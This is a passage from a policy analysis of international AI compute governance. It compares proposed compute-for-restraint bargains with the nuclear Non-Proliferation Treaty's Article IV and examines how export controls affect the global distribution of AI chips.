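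30,000 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 370.

By then, thousands of companies would have as many chips as Malawi would get from the pool if everyone received the same amount, so leaving Malawi out would hardly contain the danger.

Sharing compute could also encourage a race. Dennis and colleagues point to models of competition in which a state that receives better technology becomes more willing to race because it now has a chance of winning. Sharing profits might have the opposite effect, since a state that gets part of them loses less by coming second. This is a reason to offer strong rivals money rather than chips. Suppliers could also share AI tools that protect everyone, such as tools for cyber-defence and detecting epidemics. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit, because a satellite collision would endanger all of them.

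The objection is strongest against sharing downloadable models, because nobody can take one back if it turns out to be dangerous. It is weak against offering cash or a few hundred chips in an inspected data centre. It therefore gives suppliers a reason to choose carefully what they share, but not to withhold everything.

### Would aid deepen dependence?

Many excluded states want to develop technology of their own, and a badly designed gift can make this harder, for example if the supplier requires the recipient to use its cloud or forbids it to build competing models. Dennis and colleagues cite transfers of green technology under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, where restrictive intellectual-property terms made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology. Training programmes can also fail if the trainees leave to work abroad. According to a figure Dennis and colleagues cite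 for 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

Countries without chips already depend on others. A hospital that rents an American model has less control than one that receives a free cluster, even if the cluster comes with conditions. A gift of compute should be compared with what the country would have had otherwise. If it would have trained its own engineers and bought from several suppliers, a gift that ties it to one company could leave it worse off.

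Recipients could reduce the risk by insisting on cash that they may spend anywhere, chips inside their own borders, or models they can download, but some of these are what a supplier worried about misuse would least want to give. Belfield's proposal has this conflict, because its chips might need the same kind of regular authorisation that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Whoever controlled the authorisation could stop thieves from using the chips, but could also shut down a bank during a trade dispute.

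Chips that can be shut down only if several parties agree might satisfy both sides. Belfield lists control by several parties as a feature that future chips could have. If shutting down a cluster in Brazil required the agreement of both the United States and an international agency, the United States could still act against diversion, but it could not cut Brazil off alone. In late 2025, however, Scher and colleagues thought that on-chip controls able to resist a determined government would take another two to five years to develop, and more time to put into production. Until then, a bargain would have to rely on inspectors.

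## Whether Article IV made nuclear restrictions acceptable

People who want to trade compute for restraint usually cite the NPT as a precedent. The treaty now has 191 members, but countries had reasons to join besides the peaceful technology promised in Article IV, and they have disagreed since the 1960s about what the suppliers promised. The treaty's wide membership therefore doesn't establish that Article IV made its restrictions acceptable.

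### What the suppliers promised

The first of Article IV's two paragraphs protects every party's "inalienable right" to develop and use civilian nuclear energy. It rules out discrimination between parties, but the right covers only activities that comply with Articles I and II. In Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article I, the nuclear states promise not to help them do so. A country that uses a civilian programme as cover for a weapon therefore cannot claim the right. Drawing on 30 years at the US State Department, Goodman (2026) points out in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that this paragraph recognises a right states already had as sovereigns, rather than granting a new one.

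In Article IV's second paragraph, all parties undertake to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help to develop peaceful applications, with due consideration for poorer regions. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets no quantity, price or deadline for this help and does not list any technologies that suppliers must sell.

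According to Goodman, the negotiators left these details out deliberately. Several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out rights to particular technologies and a duty to supply fuel, but none were adopted. The United States told the other negotiators that the promise would not override export laws or compel anyone to sell. This reading carries weight because the United States drafted the text jointly with the Soviet Union. Still, the promise must require something of suppliers. A supplier could refuse to provide a single sensitive plant and still claim to be facilitating the fullest possible exchange, but it could hardly claim this if it turned down every developing country.

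Non-aligned countries read much more into the same words. In a 2019 paper, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties wrote that developed countries "shall extend their assistance" when members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) request it. The treaty does not require countries to supply on request. The group's demand that suppliers add no conditions beyond full inspections is more persuasive. It repeated that demand for the 2026 review conference, saying that full inspections provide "credible assurances" of peaceful use. Goodman replies that inspections create only a presumption of peaceful use, and that the treaty does not bar suppliers from setting further conditions.

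Article V promised non-nuclear states a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that excluded the cost of research. Interest in digging canals with atomic bombs faded, and no country ever received this service under the treaty. A compute bargain that promised a particular generation of chips could become worthless even sooner.

### The quarrel over enrichment

About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise that share, to about 4 percent for a typical power reactor or about 90 percent for a weapon. Most of the sorting comes early. Ignoring losses, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms reaches 4 percent by discarding about 825 of the 993 unwanted ones, since

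7 ÷ (7 + 168) = 4 percent.

It then has to discard only about 167 more to reach 90 percent. A country that makes reactor fuel has therefore done most of the enrichment needed for bomb material and can do the rest with the same machines.

The treaty does not mention or forbid enrichment. In *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy’ Dilemma?*, a brief from an Indian defence institute, Pandey (2026) concludes that Iran's claim to enrich is perhaps not legally wrong. The history supports this. US officials told other negotiators in the 1960s, and the US Senate in 1968, that non-nuclear states could enrich and stockpile uranium under inspection. Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all joined the treaty as non-nuclear states and have enrichment plants.

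*The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), from Iran's mission in Vienna, goes further. It claims a right to a "full national nuclear fuel cycle" and calls any measure that hampers it, even partly, a material breach of the treaty. This claim leaves out Iran's own obligations. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities, and in 2005 the agency's board found it in non-compliance. By 2025, on the IAEA figures that Pandey quotes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, far above what a power reactor needs. That stock contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Pandey describes the enrichment as a protest and a negotiating tactic after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, which had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent.

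Some suppliers have tried to narrow the right of access to nuclear technology. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) records that France once argued that the right covers only non-sensitive items. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed guaranteeing reactor fuel to countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel). He also wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse equipment for either to any country without a full-scale working plant. That would have permanently divided countries by whether they had such a plant in 2004.

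In 2011 the group agreed on criteria that a buyer could meet, including complying with the NPT and accepting stricter inspections, instead of adopting Bush's rule. Brazil and Argentina objected to the stricter inspections, and the group accepted their regional inspection system as an alternative for the time being. Both countries were members and could block a decision. Brazil therefore helped shape a restriction on nuclear technology, but it could comment on the chip restriction only after it was made.

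A few countries have traded the right away. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing, and it has since built four reactors with South Korean help. Others saw the 2004 fuel offer as an attempt to take away a right they might want later. Both reactions are reasonable, because the Emirates wanted reactors and had no fuel plant to give up, while a country planning its own fuel industry would have lost much more.

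The vagueness of Article IV probably helped get the treaty signed, but countries have argued about its meaning ever since. At a forum in Doha on 5 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the treaty allows civilian enrichment up to 3.75 percent. The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* points out that the treaty sets no limit. The next day, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), Iranian diplomats in Vienna denied that any binding agreement caps enrichment at 3 percent.

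### What developing countries received

Suppliers keep their promise most visibly through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which trains staff and buys equipment for work such as radiotherapy, crop breeding, pest control and locating groundwater. Goodman reports that the agency's annual spending on this help rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. That is about 50 percent more than inflation, population growth and new members would explain. Over the same period, the number of countries with nuclear power rose from six to more than 30, mostly through government agreements and commercial contracts rather than aid.

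The sums are small for a worldwide bargain. At about $31,000 for an H100,

$156,000,000 ÷ $31,000 ≈ 5,000 chips,

which is a tenth of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single middle-tier country import over three years.

Most of the money comes from a fund to which governments contribute voluntarily. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) gives the fund's target for that year as €96 million, of which members paid 95 percent. Rich countries fall much further short of their general aid target. The United States and China together supplied 41 percent of the payments to the fund, while 50 of the agency's 177 members paid nothing. Extra donations, fees and other income brought the programme's total to €135.4 million. Voluntary funding is less secure than compulsory dues, though. Across the whole agency in 2024, voluntary contributions fell by 11.4 percent while revenue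 from dues grew by 2 percent, according to the IAEA's accounts.

Roughly 150 countries and territories receive help, and some gain far more than others. The agency normally charges a recipient 5 percent of the cost of its national projects. Botswana's charge for 2024 was €76,391, which implies projects worth about €1.5 million, more than 100 times the €13,440 Botswana paid into the fund. Brazil's charge was €100,678, which implies projects worth about €2 million, roughly the same as its contribution of €1.86 million. These figures leave out regional projects. The programme therefore benefits poorer members, but it can't explain why Brazil stays in the treaty.

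Developing countries want the programme to be bigger and complain mainly about export controls. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on peaceful uses of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024, each time with more support, according to Maletta and colleagues. China sponsored all three, although it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Western suppliers point to the aid they already give. Goodman, who spent his career on the supplier side, finds little empirical evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights. But refusals are hard to count, because companies and governments often keep them private and some buyers never apply. The complaints also don't establish how much trade the controls have prevented.

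### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure largely to one sentence in paragraph 15 of the last draft, that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

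Technical cooperation did not cause the breakdown. The last draft still had a section on peaceful uses, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The failure does more damage to another assumption behind the treaty, that admitting inspectors makes a country safer. Iran's foreign minister said in December that the treaty had failed to protect his country, and Iranian lawmakers have been considering a bill to leave it. The United States replies that Iran is a "prolific Treaty violator" that withholds access and information from inspectors. Even if that is true, other governments have now seen that membership and inspections do not rule out an attack.

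The treaty stays in force without a final document. The next review conference is due in 2031.

### Did assistance lead to restraint?

Researchers can observe whether a country starts a weapons programme, but not whether it considers the rule against one legitimate. Most studies of the treaty therefore examine restraint, which a country may show because it accepts the rule, fears punishment or never wanted the bomb.

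Countries with no interest in the bomb are more likely to join the treaty, so simply comparing members with non-members would exaggerate its effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their result suggests that the treaty matters, but it does not separate the effect of Article IV from those of inspections or of neighbours making the same promise.

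The evidence for security guarantees is more direct. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber combined statistical analysis with a study of South Korea, and found that countries under a nuclear ally's protection were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions rarely stop a weapons programme that has begun, but that their main effect is to deter countries from starting one. Since the late 1970s, when American threats of sanctions became credible, countries that depended heavily on the United States have mostly not started programmes. The countries that did start them had less to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed.

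These causes are hard to separate from civilian assistance, as South Korea's case shows. In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French reprocessing plant. It dropped the plan in 1976 after the United States warned that the purchase would endanger American help with civilian reactors and the wider security relationship. Civilian assistance contributed to South Korea's restraint because Washington could withdraw it, not because the benefit made South Korea more willing to accept the rule.

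In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that suppliers gave civilian nuclear assistance mainly to allies, enemies of their enemies, and democracies. A recipient that shows restraint may therefore be responding to its alliance with the supplier rather than to the assistance.

Brazil is a useful test because Article IV was open to it from the beginning. It still refused for three decades to join the NPT, which it considered discriminatory. In 1991, after both countries had returned to civilian rule, Brazil and its long-standing rival Argentina set up a joint inspection agency. Brazil joined the NPT only in 1998. Article IV promised the same technology then as in 1968, so that promise can't explain the change. Better relations with Argentina and the return to civilian rule are more likely causes.

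On this evidence, protection, pressure and trust between neighbours did more than peaceful assistance to produce restraint. Assistance may still have affected whether countries found the treaty fair. Non-aligned governments complain that suppliers break Article IV rather than arguing that the treaty should end, which suggests they see some value in the article.

### Did assistance spread the danger?

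Some researchers believe Article IV works against the rest of the treaty. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. He argues that training and reactors make a bomb seem cheaper and easier to build, which tempts leaders who have a reason to want one. India fits this account because it used a Canadian reactor for its 1974 explosion.

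In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that IAEA technical cooperation on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, was a significant factor in countries' decisions to seek weapons since 1972. The finding does not apply to the agency's help with cancer treatment or pest control. The result is awkward for the agency, which both provides the fuel-cycle assistance and inspects the recipients.

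Both findings may have cause and effect reversed, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to request civilian help, particularly with the fuel cycle. Weapons programmes are also rare, so a few cases can change a statistical result. Since the treaty took effect in 1970, the countries known to have acquired nuclear weapons for the first time are India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal.

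In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller challenged the general link, finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. A power programme gives a country skills useful for building weapons, but it also attracts scrutiny from inspectors and intelligence agencies and leaves the country with more to lose if suppliers cut it off. Fuhrmann counts a much wider range of nuclear cooperation, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other.

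The type of assistance probably matters more than the amount. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries which received sensitive help, such as weapon designs, bomb material or enrichment and reprocessing plants, were more likely to acquire weapons. Together, the studies suggest that suppliers can share radiotherapy freely and power reactors fairly freely, but should be careful with enrichment plants.

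### An AI chip is more like a centrifuge than a reactor

AI hardware is much harder to sort in this way. A country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without owning a centrifuge, but a hospital and a frontier laboratory may want the same processors and differ only in how many they use and for what. Enrichment is the closest nuclear parallel, because the same centrifuges can make fuel or bomb material, and Article IV's promise has caused the most conflict there. A compute bargain would raise the same difficulty with every chip in a large data centre.

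Hosted compute is the closest equivalent to imported fuel, because the customer gets the benefit without the sensitive equipment. The reaction to Bush's offer suggests that many governments would suspect hosted compute was meant to keep them dependent, even if it was cheap and reliable.

Nuclear inspectors also have physical material to measure. Under Article III, non-nuclear states accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, and even dust can reveal what a plant has made. Particles of highly enriched uranium helped to expose Iran's undeclared work in 2003. An inspector can count AI chips, but a chip carries no physical trace of the models it has trained, so the inspector would need to rely on the operator's records or monitor the chips as they run.

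The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb also changes little over time, because it depends mostly on physics. But the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, so a limit that was right when negotiators signed a treaty would soon be too high.

Most members of the NPT also gave up little by joining, because they could not build nuclear weapons or did not want them. Those that chose not to have nuclear power could generate electricity in other ways, and only about one country in six has nuclear power today. Compute has many more civilian uses than nuclear technology, so a country that accepts a tight limit on it gives up more. Suppliers of compute would therefore have to offer much more in return than the modest help that nuclear suppliers have provided.

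### Signing a treaty and appearing on a list

The two superpowers dominated the NPT negotiations, but they could not force any country to join. The treaty took effect only after the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other countries had ratified it. Article X allows a country to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. India has never joined. Brazil had no comparable choice about the chip licensing list and cannot withdraw from it.

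Members of the NPT also promise one another restraint, which protects Brazil and Argentina from each other whatever the suppliers do. When a Brazilian company applies for a chip licence, the United States gains some assurance that the chips will not be diverted, but Brazil gains no promise of restraint from a neighbour or an American laboratory. Free computing time would compensate Brazil for part of its loss, but the rule would still be imposed from outside rather than agreed as part of a bargain.

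Several features of the nuclear system would still be worth copying. The 2011 enrichment criteria suggest that countries can accept a strict condition if they help to write it and can meet it by their own conduct. Shared compute would be more dependable if it were funded by compulsory dues rather than yearly pledges. Buyers can also help to enforce the controls. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Zangger Committee of nuclear exporters expects NPT members to use its control list when deciding whether to re-export what they have bought. A similar promise from Brazil would address the risk of diversion, which is Washington's stated reason for requiring a licence.

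An AI treaty should be more specific than Article IV about what suppliers owe. It could guarantee each compliant country a stated amount of computing time and let an outside body adjust the amount as technology changes. This would be harder to negotiate than "the fullest possible exchange", but a country would know when a supplier had broken its promise.

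## How unequally compute is spread, and whether export controls widen the gap

A treaty that guaranteed computing time to countries without enough of it would need a way to measure who those countries are. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves 18 percent for everyone else. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's people, and the countries outside it and China have about 79 percent. Per person, the United States therefore has

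(72 ÷ 4.2) ÷ (18 ÷ 79) ≈ 75

times as much compute as those other countries. Analysts call this inequality the compute divide. Export controls are one possible cause, and the evidence for it is much better in China's case than in Malawi's.

### What each count leaves out

Nobody publishes a full inventory of the world's AI chips, so researchers rely on partial counts. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) counts cloud regions, which are groups of large data centres where a cloud company rents out computing. Countries in its "Compute North" have chips suited to training, those in the "Compute South" have chips suited mainly to inference, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no AI chips in the public cloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a later count by the same researchers, in which 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips. Those 132 regions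 were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had chips for training.

The method in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* is easy to repeat because it relies on reading the websites and customer pages of nine cloud providers, which together receive over 70 percent of the world's spending on public cloud services. But it counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with 100,000, and it leaves out chips that companies or governments keep for their own use. The results are therefore a good guide to where a start-up can rent a chip locally, but they can't reliably show how much compute a country has.

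The Top500, the best-known list of supercomputers, ranks machines by how fast they solve a mathematical problem using 64-bit numbers, although AI mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Owners choose whether to submit a machine, and Chinese owners have largely stopped doing so. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, still used the list in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, which found that the United States had about a third of the listed machines and more than half of their combined performance.

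*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) is more relevant because it covers machines built for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites its main result, that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the total performance of the machines listed and China about 15 percent. However, the list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

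Epoch AI's *AI data centers* takes a third approach, using satellite images and permits. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites that held an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. The method works well for very large buildings with their own power supply, but 300 chips in the basement of a health ministry would not show up on a satellite image.

The 72 percent figure at the start of this section comes from customs records and estimates of domestic production. Customs data cover both small and large buyers, but they can fail to trace goods that pass through several countries and can miss smuggled chips, as the mismatch Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records suggests. Still, the supercomputer list has quite different weaknesses and also puts the American share at about three-quarters, so that figure is fairly secure, though China's share is less certain.

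Surveys measure AI use rather than hardware. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of firms using AI in developing countries had risen rapidly to match the American rate. It also found wider gaps for more complex uses of AI, and between small and large firms. A survey that records only whether a firm uses AI would count a shop that translates its menus with AI the same as a bank that has built its own fraud model.

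### Rich and poor countries

Most figures by income group cover all data centres, including those that store email and photographs. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) quotes a World Bank report from June 2026, which estimated that developing economies had less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity and the 24 poorest had less than 0.1 percent. Countries in the Bank's low-income group have about 700 million people, about 8.5 percent of the world's population, so the poorest economies have less than an eightieth of the capacity they would have if it were divided evenly by population.

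The quarter held by developing economies includes China's data centres, so the other developing economies together have considerably less than a quarter. Their share of AI compute is probably even smaller, because AI chips are much less widespread than ordinary servers.

Countries can also rent computing from abroad, but poor ones rent very little. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), high-income countries bought 84 percent of American cloud exports in 2023. Upper-middle-income countries bought 14 percent and lower-middle-income countries 2 percent. Low-income countries' share rounded to zero.

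### Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The share located in the United States is almost the same, but ownership and location are different measures. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia, for example, counts towards Malaysia's share by location and America's by ownership. The estimate comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database, which does not record where companies have put their chips.

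The countries whose companies own parts of the AI industry can differ a lot from the countries where those parts are located. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the industry into 137 elements, from raw materials to finished services, and recorded which ones each country had. Swiss-based companies were linked to nine elements, but only one was located in Switzerland. Vietnam had four on its territory, but only one was linked to a Vietnamese company. Liu and Turobov warn that neither ownership nor location is enough to give a government control.

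American companies also run much of the computing that stands abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. If the same proportion held for AI compute, then

72 + (0.48 × 28) ≈ 85 percent

of the world's total would either stand in the United States or have an American operator. This is only a rough estimate, since investment is an imperfect substitute for computing capacity. But it helps to explain why a country can have large data centres and still feel dependent, because the US government has legal power over the companies that run them.

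Use is spread much more evenly. In mid-2025 more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). But traffic doesn't measure compute, since a pupil who asks one question and an engineer who sets a model to work for hours may each make one visit, though the engineer uses far more processing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute leading developers use for research, training and inference, but these are company figures and don't show how much of that compute serves users in countries such as Brazil.

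A survey of use taken while access was uninterrupted would also miss the risk of losing it. Foreign users of Anthropic's most advanced models were cut off in 2026 and, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July.

### When a control widens the gap

An export control widens the gap between a country and the leaders only if all of these conditions hold:

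1. The country's buyers want more chips than the rule allows, and can pay for them.
2. The country has the electricity, network connections and engineers to run the extra chips.
3. Its buyers cannot make up the difference by renting compute abroad, using an exempt supplier or smuggling.
4. The refused chips go to countries that already have more, or nobody makes them.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) considers chip production a binding constraint on how fast anyone can add compute, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. When chips are this scarce, one that a seller may not ship to Brazil will probably go to the United States instead, which widens the gap. But a chip refused to China might go to Brazil, so controls on China could slightly improve Brazil's position while worsening China's.

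The timing of the divide is the best evidence that export controls did not cause all of it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues published their map of Compute Deserts in October 2024, three months before the United States announced the caps. Low-income countries bought almost no American cloud services in 2023, when American rules did not treat renting computing power as an export. The five big American companies also increased their share of the world's compute in 2024 and 2025, when nobody enforced a cap. The controls on China may account for some of that increase, but most of the countries with little compute faced no comparable restriction.

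No study seems to have isolated the effect of export controls on the compute divide. The caps never took effect, so they had no results to measure. Researchers could instead study the licence requirement of November 2026 by comparing chip imports before and after that month in the five listed countries with those in similar unlisted ones, for example Brazil with Mexico, or Thailand with the Philippines. They would have to allow for buyers who stocked up in advance, and for the possibility that Washington chose the five because their imports were already unusual.

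### A fixed limit in a growing market

A generous import limit becomes tight if it stays fixed while other countries buy more. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues, a country allowed to import 10,000 H100-equivalents a year could buy 1% of the world's new supply in a year when that supply is one million, but only 0.4% the year after.

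| Year | New supply worldwide | The country's allotment | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.00% |
| One year later | 2,500,000 | 10,000 | 0.40% |
| Two years later | 6,250,000 | 10,000 | 0.16% |

After two years the country has only 16 percent of its original share, since

1 ÷ 2.5² = 0.16.

The AI Diffusion Rule's main concession to cooperative governments was a single doubling of their allotment, which would make up for only about nine months of growth. A limit that grows with the market, like the one on H200s for China, does not fall behind in this way.

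The arithmetic doesn't show that a limit has harmed anyone. A country that would have bought 2,000 chips a year even without a limit loses share just as quickly, but not because of the limit. For a hospital whose workload hardly changes, the absolute number of chips may also matter more than the share. A developer that competes with foreign companies has more reason to worry about falling behind.

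### Poor states

The poorest countries usually fail to meet the first two conditions. Buying 50,000 H100s, the three-year cap for a middle-tier country, would have cost about $1.55 billion at $31,000 each. That is more than a tenth of Malawi's annual economic output, not counting buildings or power lines. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would also need about 70 megawatts continuously. Kenya's planned one-gigawatt data centre, whose timetable has been abandoned, would need much more power, equal to roughly a third of the country's generating capacity.

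The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says developing countries risk falling behind because of gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. Businesses told the Bank's researchers that they mainly lacked information and finance, while governments mentioned skills, connectivity and data. These answers don't completely rule out export controls as a cause, since a clinic that buys a finished AI service would be unlikely to know whether a chip licence had raised the price. But the answers suggest that lifting a control would leave most of the obstacles in place.

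The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped AI chip exports to about 120 countries, but only 33 countries had AI chips in the public cloud. Even if all 33 had been in the capped group, about 87 capped countries would have had none. The true number is probably closer to 100, because the 33 include the United States and many of its close partners. Some of the 100 may have had private clusters, but probably hardly any had close to 50,000 chips.

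Controls can still affect poor countries through their neighbours. A company in Paraguay that rents computing from a Brazilian operator may pay more, or wait longer, if the operator needs an American licence to expand. Controls explain little of the gap at present, but they could become a larger obstacle as poor countries get better electricity and more customers.

### Middle-income hubs and the Gulf

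A few middle-tier countries would have reached the cap quickly. Any country whose imports grew at the world's pace would have used up its allocation by the end of 2027 if it had bought about 5,100 H100s in 2025, because

5,100 + 12,800 + 32,000 ≈ 50,000.

That first purchase would fill only a modest data centre, drawing about 7 megawatts. Nobody has published a list of the countries buying on this scale. Judging by the cloud count, there were probably fewer than 20, since most of the 33 countries with AI chips to rent were outside the middle tier.

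Malaysia was almost certainly among them. Its data centres have about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and AI chips using 5 percent of that power would have reached the cap. Megaspeed alone imported more than twice as many chips as the cap allowed, though not all of them for Malaysia. However, about half of Malaysia's capacity reportedly serves the Chinese market, so much of the loss from a binding cap would have fallen on customers in China.

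India is a clearer case of a country that wanted the chips for itself. By late 2025 the government's IndiaAI Mission had arranged subsidised access to about 38,000 AI chips, and private companies were buying more. Not all of these chips would have counted fully against the allocation, because some were already in the country or were slower than an H100. Even so, India would probably have reached the limit before the end of 2027 unless its operators had won separate approval.

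The Gulf states could afford far more chips than the cap would have allowed. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The basic allocation for an entire country would have covered about 21,900 of the slower B200. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of investment in the government-backed projects it tracks. A cap would therefore have blocked demand mainly from a few places, some of them richer than the countries imposing it.

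A strict control could widen the gap between these hubs and the United States. Whether the current one does depends on how many licences the Bureau grants. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates also need licences, and have obtained large ones. In the five listed countries, the exemption for American-owned buyers could change who owns the chips more than how many arrive. Malaysia, for example, might keep its rank when chips are counted by location, while Malaysian companies fall behind when chips are counted by owner.

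### Embargoed states

China easily meets the first two conditions. It has electricity, engineers and large companies that want more chips. High black-market prices there also suggest that something besides money and demand limits its access to chips.

Nvidia's revenue allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In November 2023, just after the United States tightened its controls, Nvidia told investors that China and other restricted destinations had recently accounted for 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. In the quarter that ended two months later, China's share was in the mid-single digits. American demand was growing fast and would have reduced China's share anyway, but hardly by that much so soon.

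China's domestic chip production has not filled the gap. An Epoch AI forecast from September 2026, the closest thing to a modelling study, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia that year. Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

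Even here, controls explain only part of the gap. Epoch AI also estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less to spend on chips. Their revenue may be low partly because they lack compute, which makes the two causes hard to separate. Smuggling and renting chips abroad also weaken the controls' effect, and China probably uses a larger share of the world's compute than it hosts. The controls have still very likely widened the gap between China and the United States, as intended.

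The same conclusion doesn't hold for every state under an arms embargo. Group D:5 also includes the Central African Republic and South Sudan, where most people have no electricity. The United States refuses them chips under much the same rules it applies to China, but hardly anyone there could have installed a large cluster even without those rules.

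## Whether limits on frontier training spare ordinary uses

A control on AI chips would do ordinary users little harm if it restricted only frontier training. The Biden administration made roughly this claim about the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations, fell below the 1,700-chip limit for licence-free sales. It also said that the cap of 50,000 chips per country would leave enough for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses.

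The first claim is about the share of orders rather than the share of chips. If 99 buyers order 100 chips each and one buyer orders 90,000, then 99 percent of the orders are small, but they account for only about a tenth of the chips. Many ordinary users also depend on large orders. For example, a hospital that subscribes to an AI service uses chips bought by a cloud company.

### One chip, two jobs

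A language model handles text in tokens, which are fragments averaging about three-quarters of an English word. To process one token, a chip does roughly two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes about four more operations per parameter. Engineers therefore estimate the size of a training run, in floating-point operations (FLOP), as

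6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a modest model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Nearly all of this computation is matrix multiplication, as in inference, so the same chip can do both. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) made this point to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The association represents companies that sell the chips, but few engineers would disagree.

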